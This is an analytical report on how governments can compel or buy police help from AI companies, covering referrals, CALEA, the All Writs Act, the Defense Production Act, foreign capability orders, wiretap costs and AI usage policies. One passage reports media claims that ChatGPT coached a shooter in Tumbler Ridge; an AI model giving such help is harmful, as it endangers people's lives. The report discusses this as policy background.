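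Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals, more than the number of content requests it received from governments in the previous six months. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not promised that the reports will include these details.

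A case that OpenAI cited as a success shows what can go wrong when a company refers a user to the police without a warrant. A farmer in Brazil was accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies the accusation and says that investigators received only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Unlike a referral, a warrant requires a judge to review the reasons beforehand and normally specifies which parts of a conversation police will receive.

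AI companies screen conversations on a large scale for their own reasons, and governments can then press them to share what they learn. No telephone company was ever in quite this position. The nearest example is the companies that recorded customers they suspected of cheating on their bills, and those recordings sometimes reached the FBI. But carriers did not listen to everyone's calls for signs of danger.

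Canada has moved towards turning that pressure into law. A bill introduced in June would require chatbot operators above a certain size to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour and take emergency measures in a crisis, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The maximum fine would be 5 percent of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* says the bill would not require companies to report individual incidents, but GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that a new commission could issue guidance on when they should contact the police.

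Some Canadians want the law to require more. CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic in Ottawa, argues that OpenAI's voluntary promises are no substitute for enforceable duties. In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would deal with AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not establish whether he meant this bill or another.

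This somewhat supports the prediction that telephone history will repeat itself, since a company's failure to help quickly led to demands for a law. But the demands are for companies to volunteer warnings, which telephone companies never had a duty to do.

### Why CALEA does not cover a chatbot

CALEA's design rules apply to "telecommunications carriers", companies that transmit or switch other people's communications for hire. A chatbot company uses its model to answer the user's message and doesn't pass the message on to anyone else.

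The FCC extended the Act to broadband using a clause that applies only to switching and transmission services, so the clause would not cover chatbots even if people talked to them instead of telephoning their friends. The FCC also avoided the exemption for information services by separating broadband's transmission from the rest of the service. It could not do the same with a chatbot, because the customer's internet provider, not the chatbot company, transmits the messages.

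Police can already make an internet provider tap a customer's connection. They would learn little from the tap, because traffic between a user and ChatGPT is encrypted in transit. Of the two companies, only the AI company can read the conversation, and the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) doesn't apply to it.

Some features are closer to the telephone, such as ChatGPT's group chats, which since late 2025 have let several people write to one another as well as to the model. However, CALEA classes electronic messaging as an information service, so these chats appear to be exempt for the same reason as email. The Act also does not authorise police to require any specific design of a communication provider's services.

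An AI company outside CALEA may still have to help with a wiretap that a judge has approved, because Title III's duty to assist is not limited to carriers. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit considered a case in which the FBI had listened to conversations inside a car through the microphone and telephone link of its emergency assistance system. The court accepted that the law could oblige the company providing the system to help. It ruled against the FBI because the listening stopped the emergency service from working, and Title III requires wiretaps to interfere with a customer's service as little as possible.

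That ruling may protect AI companies less than it protected the carmaker's supplier. A company that runs a voice assistant could probably copy what the microphone picks up without the customer noticing any difference. A judge would still have to make the findings that Title III requires, and the company could argue that nobody had designed the product to listen all the time.

### Apple and the unfinished argument

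When no specific statute covers the help that police want, the government can turn to the All Writs Act, which the Supreme Court applied to New York Telephone in 1977. The government invoked the Act against Apple in February 2016. A married couple had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI had the husband's work iPhone, which might erase its contents after ten wrong passcodes. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove that protection from this one phone.

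Apple said the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It mainly objected that the government was making it attack its own customers' security, and that other police agencies would immediately ask for the same. The government replied that Apple still controlled the phone's software, that nobody else could install a modified version, and that Apple could afford it. A day before the hearing, the FBI said it might have another way into the phone, and a week later it withdrew its request.

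The only reasoned ruling came from a second case, a Brooklyn drug investigation in which Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to order Apple to unlock a phone. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein). Prosecutors appealed, then dropped the appeal when somebody gave them the passcode. A magistrate's decision does not bind other judges, so the question is still open ten years later.

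The Justice Department's Inspector General later found that the FBI had not searched thoroughly for alternatives in the San Bernardino case. An FBI unit had begun asking outside vendors for help only shortly before the government went to court, and one of those vendors was already close to a solution. Judges who know this may be less willing to accept the government's claim that only one company can help.

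No court has applied the 1977 tests to an AI company. The table compares the two earlier cases with a hypothetical order requiring a provider to remove a model's refusals so that detectives could use the model.

| Test | New York Telephone | Apple | A model altered for detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection with the crime | Suspects were using its lines | A suspect used a phone whose software it controlled | Usually none |
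| Burden | Slight, and the FBI paid | Weeks of work and, Apple said, weaker security | Retraining and new safety tests |
| Need for this company | The FBI found no other way | The FBI said there was none, then found one | Other models and human readers are available |
| What Congress wanted | Help with similar surveillance | Disputed | CALEA exempts information services |

The government would lose on most of these tests. Its best argument would be to define the task narrowly, as altering Claude. Only Anthropic can retrain Claude, so a judge who accepted that definition would find its help necessary. But a judge who thought the police just needed to get through the case files would not, because plenty of companies can supply a model that reads them.

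Police would have a stronger case for an order about a user's records. If a suspect used a chatbot's temporary mode, for example, police might want the company to stop deleting that person's conversations. The suspect would be a customer, the change would be small and only the company could make it. The company would reply that Congress has already written rules for stored messages and live interception, and that collecting future conversations is a wiretap. If the judge disagreed, the All Writs Act could require an AI company to change its product to supply evidence long before it required any company to supply a tool.

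### The Defense Production Act

The All Writs Act fills gaps in other laws, but the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president direct companies. Rozenshtein analysed the Defense Production Act when the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. The Biden administration had already used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. The Pentagon's threat apparently concerned a much stronger part of the Act, which contains two powers.

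The government often uses the first power, which lets it have its orders filled first when it buys a product that a company already sells. The second lets the president require companies to accept contracts and allocate their goods and services on conditions that he sets. The government used it to ration metals during the Korean War and has seldom used it since, except for medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

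The reach of this second power depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it is a new product, because the company doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive but thinks the Act's broad wording on conditions may favour the government.

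The regulations under the Act let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A provider with a usage policy might be able to invoke these exceptions, but the Commerce Department can override both.

If the government wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, the company would have a better case, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point to a definition in the Act that includes the development of critical technology. But courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague wording, and the company could also raise free speech objections. Rozenshtein expects that a company would obey under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and within days ask a court to suspend the order. The threat alone might change the company's mind.

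Rozenshtein was writing about the military, and the Act would be harder to use for police. It covers "national defense", which the Act defines to include homeland security, so Immigration and Customs Enforcement or the Border Patrol could make a plausible case for using it. A city police department that wanted help with burglaries could not, unless the president tied the work to something like terrorism or a national emergency. Congress must also renew the Act regularly, and when Rozenshtein wrote in February, the latest extension ran only through September 2026.

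### Orders to build access in other countries

British law goes further than American law in the capabilities it can require. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can serve a technical capability notice on a telecommunications operator, with a senior judge's approval. The operator must then maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption that it applied itself. Police still need a warrant to read anything.

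The definition of an operator is much wider than CALEA's. It covers services that help people create, manage or store communications, and a communication can pass "between a person and a thing". That wording fits a conversation with a chatbot well. The public cannot know whether any AI company has received a notice, because the recipient may not reveal it without permission.

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups that users anywhere in the world stored in its cloud. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the basic facts of the case secret, but the tribunal refused.

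In August Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that ministers had issued a new notice limited to British users. The United States government had put heavy pressure on Britain over the first notice, and an American AI company might hope for the same support.

A 2024 amendment lets British ministers issue notices requiring selected companies to tell them in advance about changes that would reduce the government's access to data. If OpenAI received such a notice, it would have to warn the government before encrypting ChatGPT conversations for users in Britain. American law contains nothing similar.

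Australia has had comparable powers since 2018. They apply to almost any company that offers an electronic service to people in Australia, and they let the government require new capabilities, except those that would create a systemic weakness in the product. Agencies have mostly relied on voluntary requests instead. Canada's government proposed capability orders in a border security bill in June 2025. The bill's definition of an electronic service included the processing of information, so it would have covered chatbots. The proposal met strong opposition, and that autumn ministers moved less disputed parts of the bill into a separate one.

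The European Union has so far concentrated on getting data across borders. Since 18 August 2026, a judge in one member state has been able to order a provider in another to produce a user's messages, usually within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover services that let users communicate with each other, and services for which storing data is "a defining component". A chatbot that keeps years of conversations may well qualify, but a company that deletes them quickly could argue that its chatbot does not.

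The European Commission set out further plans in a June 2025 roadmap on lawful access to data, including work on common rules for how long companies must keep records, better cross-border interception and a study of how police might read encrypted data. If retention rules came to cover chatbots, AI companies would lose their simplest way of limiting what governments can get, which is to keep few records. The Commission separately envisages public support for developing AI tools that help police analyse seized data, so European officials seem to expect to develop or buy these tools without forcing anyone to supply them.

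### A duty to sell to the police

No law in any of these countries requires a company to accept police as customers for an AI model. The British, Australian and proposed Canadian powers are meant to help investigators reach data or carry out authorised surveillance. Ordering a company to summarise case files would be a strange use of them, although the Australian list covers so many kinds of help that a government lawyer might argue it allows this.

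China's 2017 National Intelligence Law tells organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police in criminal investigations. Both laws are broad enough to cover the use of a company's AI model, and a Chinese company would have little chance of contesting that reading in court.

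American telephone companies had to sell service to the police only because, as common carriers, they had to serve any customer who paid the published rate. Some American judges and legislators have suggested treating large social media platforms as common carriers. If a legislature classified AI providers the same way, they would probably lose the right to turn away the police or any other lawful customer. This would indirectly give officials the result they want, but it would also require the companies to serve people those officials might prefer them to refuse.

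## Who paid for interception, and who pays for police AI

The law required American telephone companies to help with wiretaps, but the police also paid them for it. If the companies cooperated mainly for the money, this history would suggest that police will buy what they need from AI companies. If legal duty mattered more, it would suggest that legislators will eventually intervene. The records of who paid whom are good enough to compare the two explanations.

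### Payment for a wiretap

The 1970 amendment that let judges order carriers to help also entitled the carriers to payment "at the prevailing rates". In 1986 Congress changed this to reasonable expenses, so the law now covers a company's costs instead of its usual price. A separate rule lets companies recover the cost of finding and copying stored messages and records, in an amount they agree on with the government.

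Payment did not make companies willing to help. New York Telephone would have received its usual rates, and it still fought the court order against it up to the Supreme Court. A fee for a spare line did not ease its worry that customers would sue.

### Where CALEA's $500 million went

CALEA cost much more, because carriers had to change their equipment. Congress decided that the government would pay to modify equipment installed by 1 January 1995, and that carriers would generally pay for anything newer. Congress authorised $500 million for the older equipment, but only about $103 million had reached the fund by the end of 1997. The rest came in 2000 and 2001.

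Most of the money went to equipment manufacturers. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) reports that the FBI spent $451.7 million on software licences, which carriers could use for free, and only $7.5 million on helping carriers install, activate and test the software. Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007, which left $5,037. The FBI negotiated the manufacturers down from their opening prices, but the manufacturers refused to show the FBI their costs, so the auditors could not determine whether the government had paid a reasonable amount.

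The Congressional Research Service reported that the industry expected full compliance to cost about $1.3 billion, while the FBI's estimates ranged from $500 million to $1 billion. In 2005 the FBI settled with two carriers for $4.5 million, or roughly $2,500 a switch. Another carrier asked for $170 million, several times what remained in the fund, and the FBI considered the request unjustified.

In May 2006 the FCC settled the main argument over newer equipment by ruling that carriers had to pay for it themselves. It also refused to create a national surcharge to help them recover the money.

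### Did carriers wait to be paid?

Congress divided the cost by date, so we can compare what the same companies did when the government owed them money and when it didn't. For its 2006 audit, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General asked five landline carriers how many of their switches complied with CALEA.

| Switches | Who had to pay | Total | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than 1995 | Government | 4,135 | 1,624 (39%) |
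| Newer than 1995 | Carrier | 1,285 | 1,285 (100%) |

Four of the five carriers had older switches, and three of those four were waiting for FBI money to start or finish activating the software on these switches. One of the three had 1,900 older switches and had not activated the software on any. The FBI estimated that older switches also lagged on mobile networks, with about 50 percent compliant, compared with 90 percent of newer ones.

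Carriers complied where the law required it without paying them, and mostly waited where they had to comply only if paid. That suggests the legal duty mattered more than money. But the FBI had already bought the software for both old and new switches, so compliance was partly subsidised even on the newer ones.

The carriers may also have overstated their compliance. Their combined figures imply that just over half of their landline switches were compliant, while the FBI estimated 10 to 20 percent for the whole industry. The auditors couldn't check either number because nobody had a complete list of carriers. The Justice Department had never gone to court to enforce CALEA, and the FCC had granted hundreds of extensions, so carriers risked little by exaggerating.

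### What carriers charged

In 2012 the carriers told Congressman Edward Markey what they billed police for wiretaps. AT&T charged $325 to start one and $10 a day to maintain it, according to CBS News' *Verizon, AT&T get most bucks from feds for wiretaps*. Verizon charged $775 for the first month and $500 for each month after that, and two smaller carriers charged about $250 per wiretap. At those rates, AT&T would have charged $795 for a 47-day wiretap, the average length in 2025, and Verizon would have charged $1,275. Most companies did not charge in emergencies, and the law did not let them charge for basic logs of who called whom.

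AT&T estimated that it collected $24 million from the government for all kinds of requests between 2007 and 2011. About 100 employees handled the requests, so the payments were roughly $48,000 a year per employee, which might not have covered their salaries and benefits. The company's total revenue in 2011 was about $127 billion. Verizon collected $3 million to $5 million a year and said it billed for only part of its expenses. Anne Flaherty, who reported the fees for the Associated Press, said in Marketplace's *Even the NSA gets a Verizon bill with some surprise charges* (2013) that the companies probably made little or no profit, but that nobody could really know. The FBI told her it did not know how much it paid in total.

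John Prather, a former New York prosecutor, disagreed. He sued the big carriers in 2009, claiming that they could copy a call to the police with little effort and that their bills were "monstrously more" than a competitive market would allow. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the carriers had overcharged. Al Gidari, a lawyer for telephone and technology companies, thought carriers were more likely to undercharge, because the penalties for overbilling the government are severe. He represented the industry, but the totals support him, since a company of AT&T's size had little reason to risk a fraud case for a few million dollars a year.

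The cost of wiretaps mattered far more to small police agencies. In the auditors' survey, 641 agencies had done no electronic surveillance in 2004. Most said they had not needed to, but 146 said they could not afford it. Only eight said that a carrier had been unable to do it, which was the problem CALEA was meant to solve. A New York official, complaining partly about the carriers' fees, said that "the carriers are doing what the criminals couldn't do".

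Some privacy advocates want companies to charge police for surveillance. Christopher Soghoian, then at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that even a one-dollar fee slows police down a little and leaves a paper trail. But he did not want companies to profit from surveillance, and AT&T already had a service that came close to that.

### Hemisphere

In 2007 AT&T began searching its call records on behalf of drug investigators, in a programme called Hemisphere. The database went back to 1987 and grew by about four billion records a day. It covered every call that passed through an AT&T switch, so it included calls by many customers of other companies.

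An investigator sent in a telephone number with an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without asking a judge. An AT&T analyst ran the search and returned the results within an hour in an emergency and within five days otherwise. If a suspect had thrown away a phone, the analysts' software searched for a new number with a similar pattern of calls. The analysts could also supply the records of everyone the suspect had been in contact with. EFF found that they worked inside law enforcement offices in Los Angeles, Houston and Atlanta, and that federal drug-control money paid their salaries. An Associated Press report in the Press Herald said there were four analysts.

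A letter from Senator Ron Wyden (2023) includes the White House drug office's record of its spending on the programme. The office gave $1.4 million in 2009 and slightly more in 2010, but only $500,000 in 2012. The funding stopped when the *New York Times* exposed the programme in 2013, though some regional drug task forces went on paying AT&T directly. The office's funding resumed at $300,000 in 2017. The grants listed up to 2022 total about $6.2 million. AT&T earned more than that, because other agencies also bought access. The Next Web's *AT&T is making millions by selling your phone records to law enforcement* (2016) cites documents showing that agencies paid between $100,000 and more than $1 million a year.

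AT&T did more for Hemisphere than the law required. A subpoena can make a company hand over records it has, but federal rules require carriers to keep long-distance billing records for only 18 months, and AT&T kept them for decades. No law made it look for replacement phones either. It did these things because somebody paid for them. The sums were so small for AT&T, however, that it may have cared more about goodwill with the federal government, a major customer, though this is a guess.

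AT&T did not want the public to know about its role in Hemisphere. EFF published a clause from AT&T's contract that barred agencies from using the data as evidence unless they had no other evidence, and required them not to name AT&T. Police who found a useful number through Hemisphere would get the same records again with an ordinary subpoena and mention only the subpoena in court.

Officials also had doubts about the programme. According to The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program* (2025), a supervisor at the Drug Enforcement Administration asked in 2007 for assurance that it was legal, and the agency's lawyers never finished their answer. The FBI suspended its own use for some months in 2010. In September 2024 the Biden administration told Wyden's office that it had stopped funding the programme.

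Hemisphere is the closest precedent in telephone history for what AI companies now sell to police, because AT&T chose to analyse data for investigators in return for money. The big difference is that AT&T also supplied the data, while Closure and Longeye work on files that a department already has. An AI provider that was paid to search its own users' conversations for detectives would be doing much the same as AT&T, but none has announced such a service.

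### Companies that lived on interception

The FCC's 2006 ruling also allowed carriers to hire "trusted third parties", whose whole business was interception. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes these as private companies that check a carrier's compliance, run its intercepts and keep the intercept records.

One internet telephone company told the 2006 auditors that a specialist charged it about $100,000 to develop its interception system, $14,000 to $15,000 a month to run it, and $2,000 for each intercept. Running the system cost at least $168,000 a year even without any wiretaps, and none of the internet telephone companies the auditors interviewed had yet received a request for one. The company's officials also complained that the work kept their programmers from building new features for customers. By comparison, Verizon later charged police $775 for the first month of a wiretap.

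Many of these specialists had customers only because the law required carriers to be ready for interception. Others sell directly to governments. Cognyte, an Israeli company that makes interception and analysis systems, had revenue of about $350 million in the year to January 2025. So interception was profitable for the companies that sold the equipment and service, and carriers were among those who paid.

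### What AI companies charge governments

AI providers have competed to give governments their products for almost nothing through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates one price for many agencies. In September 2025, xAI offered its Grok models for $0.42 per agency (GSA, 2025).

OpenAI then extended its discount beyond the federal government. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement running from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. The agreement cuts the monthly licence fee from $15 per user to nothing and halves the price of usage. The offer also covers state, local and tribal governments, so OpenAI estimates the eligible workforce at about 23 million people. According to GSA, buyers need not commit to a minimum spend and can order from OpenAI, a reseller or a cloud marketplace. A city police department appears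 to qualify, although OpenAI's usage policy still requires the company's approval for law enforcement uses.

Its rivals' offers are narrower. Anthropic gives federal agencies 40 percent off usage, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in October in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google charges federal agencies $0.47 each for Gemini, and that price now lasts until 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

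GSA says its AI agreements have saved the government $1.4 billion. That figure presumably measures the discount from list prices, at which agencies would have bought far less. The companies hope to make money later, from usage. Wilkinson notes that agencies had come to depend on promotional prices before the new terms arrived, and that analysts at the research firm Gartner think usage charges are hard to predict. Phone carriers, by contrast, had no reason to offer discounted wiretaps to get police used to them.

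### Axon, Palantir and the money in between

Most police will probably use these models through another company's product. Axon, whose revenue was about $2.1 billion in 2024, sells its AI as an addition to equipment that many departments already buy from it. This makes it hard to tell from a contract what the AI itself costs.

Police do drop products that disappoint them. Cushing, Masnick and Maass report in *Axon stories* that Manchester, New Hampshire, was the first department to test Draft One and dropped it in 2024, after a study found that officers were not filing reports any faster. Anchorage dropped it the same year for the same reason. But Anchorage later signed its five-year contract with Closure, so one disappointing product had not put the department off AI.

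Palantir sells software that joins an agency's databases together and lets staff query them using models from several providers. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded it $30 million for a system to track deportation cases, the same amount as eighty contracts the size of Anchorage's with Closure. City police departments buy separately and in small amounts, while one federal agency can be worth a great deal to an integrator. It is not public how much of either contract goes to the companies that make the models.

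### One wiretap or a year of AI

The U.S. Courts put the average cost of a wiretap in 2025 at $92,963, and the federal average at $98,716. For a mid-sized police department with 250 ChatGPT users, licences would normally cost $45,000 a year, at $15 per user per month.

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| One average wiretap | $92,963 |
| ChatGPT licences for 250 people, one year, normal price | $45,000 |
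| The same licences under the 2026 agreement | $0 |
| Closure in Anchorage, one year | $75,000 |

One wiretap costs as much as two years of licences for the whole department at the normal price. Under the 2026 agreement, the department would pay only for usage. The price of one wiretap would give each employee about $31 a month, enough to buy usage that normally costs $62. Few officers would need that much for drafting emails, but detectives who loaded hundreds of hours of jail calls might. The research firm Forrester has warned that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the bill.

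The wiretap average is rough because it covers only the 804 wiretaps for which officials reported costs, fewer than half of the year's total. The average includes the cost of monitoring calls, while the licence price leaves out the time officers spend using the software and checking its output. Wiretaps and the software also do different jobs.

Still, the carrier's fee is a tiny part of what a wiretap costs. Even Verizon's $1,275 for 47 days is only about 1.4 percent of the average cost. Most of the rest probably pays for people to listen. If software could do the first round of listening, as AI companies now offer, wiretaps would become much cheaper.

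### How much police are worth to AI companies

State and local police agencies in the United States had about 1.2 million full-time employees, according to the federal government's 2018 count. If all of them had a ChatGPT licence at the normal price, OpenAI would receive about $216 million a year, less than 2 percent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. Usage charges would add to this, but the 2026 agreement halves them and removes the licence fee.

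Police are about 5 percent of the government workforce that OpenAI hopes to serve, so a provider could afford to lose them if the rest of government stayed. Anthropic's experience suggests that other agencies might stay, since GSA expanded its agreement with the company while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Integrators such as Axon are more exposed because police are their core customers. Pressure on providers to allow more police uses is therefore likely to come from integrators as well as from police chiefs.

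Requests for users' records cost an AI company money, as wiretaps cost carriers, because it has to pay people to handle them. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, OpenAI can bill for some of that work, but Gidari said online companies often charged too little because tracking the costs was more expensive than absorbing them. Doing more of this work than the law requires would only cost OpenAI more. Selling tools to the police can bring in money, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to do more for them in that business than any law requires.

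## What AI companies' rules say about police use

If the money in police contracts weakens AI companies' limits, their published rules should have become looser since 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI have changed theirs in both directions. Anthropic at first banned nearly all police use of Claude and now bans only certain uses, but over the same period it made its rules on choosing suspects and on surveillance stricter. OpenAI relaxed an early restriction on police in 2024, then in 2026 began to require its own approval for law enforcement work.

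### Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September 2023, barred businesses from using Claude for "any law enforcement application". It made two exceptions for American agencies. They could use Claude for back-office work such as accounting, call centre support and summarising documents. They could also use it to analyse data "for the location of missing persons and other applications", provided this did not impair anyone's liberty or rights. Separate rules banned facial recognition, covert tracking, predictive policing, and decisions about parole or sentencing.

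The words "and other applications" left a large gap. A detective using Claude to search a suspect's messages was analysing data, and could argue that a search under a warrant violated nobody's rights. On 6 June 2024 Anthropic narrowed the exception to missing persons, including in human trafficking cases, and "other related applications". But it also loosened the rules by letting police outside the United States use the exceptions and adding internal training to the list of back-office work.

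The 2024 version also banned emotion recognition, and systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as a person's race, political opinions or trade union membership. The biometric rule follows the European Union's AI Act almost word for word. EU governments had given the Act its final approval about two weeks earlier, so at least one of Anthropic's limits on American police seems to have started as European law.

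The same version added an exception that matters more than any of the bans. It let Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if Anthropic judged the remaining safeguards adequate. Later that month the company said it was using such exceptions to let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence. The wording does not limit the exception to intelligence agencies, so Anthropic could agree special terms with a police department, and local residents could not tell from the published policy that it had.

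The next rewrite took effect on 15 September 2025. In 2024 the relevant section's heading had ruled out "Law Enforcement" purposes in general. The 2025 heading, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, ruled out "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes", which implies that others are permitted.

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and reverses the presumption of 2023. The company now states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", so a police department may use Claude unless a specific rule forbids the intended use.

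Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that Claude may not decide or recommend whom to investigate, arrest or charge. The 2024 policy covered parole and sentencing, which come at the end of a case, and "predictive policing", which it did not define. The 2026 rule is more detailed and applies from the start of a case. It also covers recommendations, so a department cannot comply by having an officer approve the model's choice.

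Anthropic also widened its ban on tracking people without their consent. The ban covers their location, biometrics, movements, online activity, communications and contacts, and it now expressly includes tracking "through analysis of previously collected data". Customers also may not build tools for such tracking. Wittes had advised the company not to restrict analysis, so the new wording is closer to Amodei's view of the danger. It also partly defines the domestic surveillance that Anthropic refuses to support.

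Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules and says they draw on surveillance misuse the company had observed in the past year. Even if Anthropic was already enforcing the rule on suspects, writing it down matters because, as Cornelißen points out, a customer or a company's own lawyers can now hold a software team to the text. A rival or a defence lawyer can also quote it against an integrator that sells to police.

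*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares how the last two versions of Anthropic's policy handle enforcement. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could restrict a customer's access if it learned of a violation. Now it only has to suspect one, and it can also respond with a warning. A police department might find a suspicion hard to rebut without revealing details of an investigation.

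| In force from | Starting point | What police could do | What police could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Police use banned, with exceptions for US agencies | Back-office work, finding missing persons, some other data analysis | Facial recognition, predictive policing, parole and sentencing decisions |
| June 2024 | Police use banned, with exceptions for all police | Back-office work, finding missing persons and related analysis | The same, plus emotion recognition and some biometric profiling |
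| September 2025 | Only "prohibited" police purposes banned | Other police purposes, by implication | Purposes on Anthropic's list |
| November 2026 | No industry excluded | Anything the rules do not forbid | Choosing whom to investigate, arrest or charge; tracking people without consent, even in stored data |

The prediction that police will simply buy what they need fits Anthropic's decision to allow its customers to do ordinary police work by default. It doesn't fit the other changes, because a company giving way to police buyers would probably not have extended its surveillance ban to stored data, which detectives mostly work with.

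### OpenAI's approval rule

Until late 2022, OpenAI required all developers to submit the applications they built on its models for approval. According to the changelog in OpenAI's current policy, the company stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications in November. It said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

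In 2023 OpenAI's policy barred high-risk government decision-making, and named law enforcement and criminal justice as examples. In January 2024 OpenAI replaced this with a narrower rule against high-stakes automated decisions in areas such as law enforcement, so an officer who used the model's answer to reach their own decision no longer broke the rules. The October 2025 version kept that approach by requiring human review. It required OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence work but not for police work.

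Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has barred customers from using its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as incorporating principles the company already had for national security partnerships, so OpenAI may have reviewed some police customers before adding the rule to its public policy.

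Before approving a customer, OpenAI considers who it is, what it wants to do and what safeguards it has, and may ask for written terms. The approval covers only that customer, use and set of conditions. Approved customers must still keep human judgement over high-stakes decisions and may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance or to evade legal oversight.

Two other rules affect detectives directly. One is OpenAI's human review requirement, which it extended from decisions to any action that materially affects someone's rights, giving "submissions" as an example. Under that wording, an AI agent could not file a warrant application that no officer had read. The other forbids predicting whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". This also resembles the EU's AI Act, and the word "solely" narrows the rule. A model that ranked suspects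 only by their age and neighbourhood would break it, but one that ranked them by phone records and witness statements would not.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI or Anthropic is now stricter with police. Anthropic's public rules bar Claude from picking suspects. OpenAI has no such absolute ban, and what its police customers may do depends on approvals that it doesn't publish. The approval rule restricts little if OpenAI approves nearly every department, but if it turns many away, the rule is the toughest restriction any of the large providers has adopted. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many police applications it receives and refuses, much as it already does with government requests for user data.

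### Microsoft, Google, Meta and xAI

Microsoft said in 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to American police until there was a national law governing it, and its code of conduct for AI services still forbids that use. In May 2024 a new version of the code appeared to bar American police departments from using its hosted OpenAI models for any purpose. Microsoft soon said this was an error and that the ban covered only facial recognition. A full ban would have cut off Axon's Draft One, which had launched a month earlier.

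The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It also forbids automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas, unless a human supervises them. It does not mention the police. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms.

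Meta's Llama models are free for anyone to download, under a licence that forbids military use but has no equivalent rule for police. In late 2024 Meta exempted the American government and its contractors from the military ban. The licence also restricts the use of people's private information, but only where the user has no legal right to it, and a warrant would normally give police that right. xAI's policy of January 2025 is short and mostly requires users to obey the law and not harm anyone.

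A rule to obey the law adds nothing to an American police department's existing duties. xAI and Meta therefore come close to allowing everyone all lawful uses, and a government doesn't have to negotiate for that permission.

### What the rules mean for three police tasks

The table shows how these policies would apply to three things a detective might want, assuming that an American police department has a warrant for the messages and an officer checks the model's answers. Some entries are judgements, because the companies have not publicly ruled on these cases.

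| Policy | Summarise a report | Search seized messages | Rank suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Yes | Only to find a missing person, or similar | No |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | With approval | With approval | With approval, and not on traits or profiling alone |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, but no facial recognition | With human oversight |
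| Google, December 2024 | Yes | Unclear | With human supervision |
| Meta (Llama) and xAI | If lawful | If lawful | If lawful |

Anthropic allowed police to summarise reports even when it banned nearly all other police uses, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to refuse it. OpenAI's rule doesn't make clear how much police work counts as a law enforcement purpose. It probably doesn't cover a department that uses ChatGPT to write a job advertisement, but it probably does cover one that uses it to summarise a burglary report.

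Searching seized messages is a harder case, and it is what police most want from tools like Longeye and Closure. Suppose a detective loads the contents of a murder suspect's phone and asks whom the suspect contacted in the week before the killing. The suspect has not consented, the question concerns his communications and contacts, and the data are "previously collected". If this counts as tracking him, Anthropic's 2026 policy forbids it even with a warrant, because the rule depends on consent, not legal authority.

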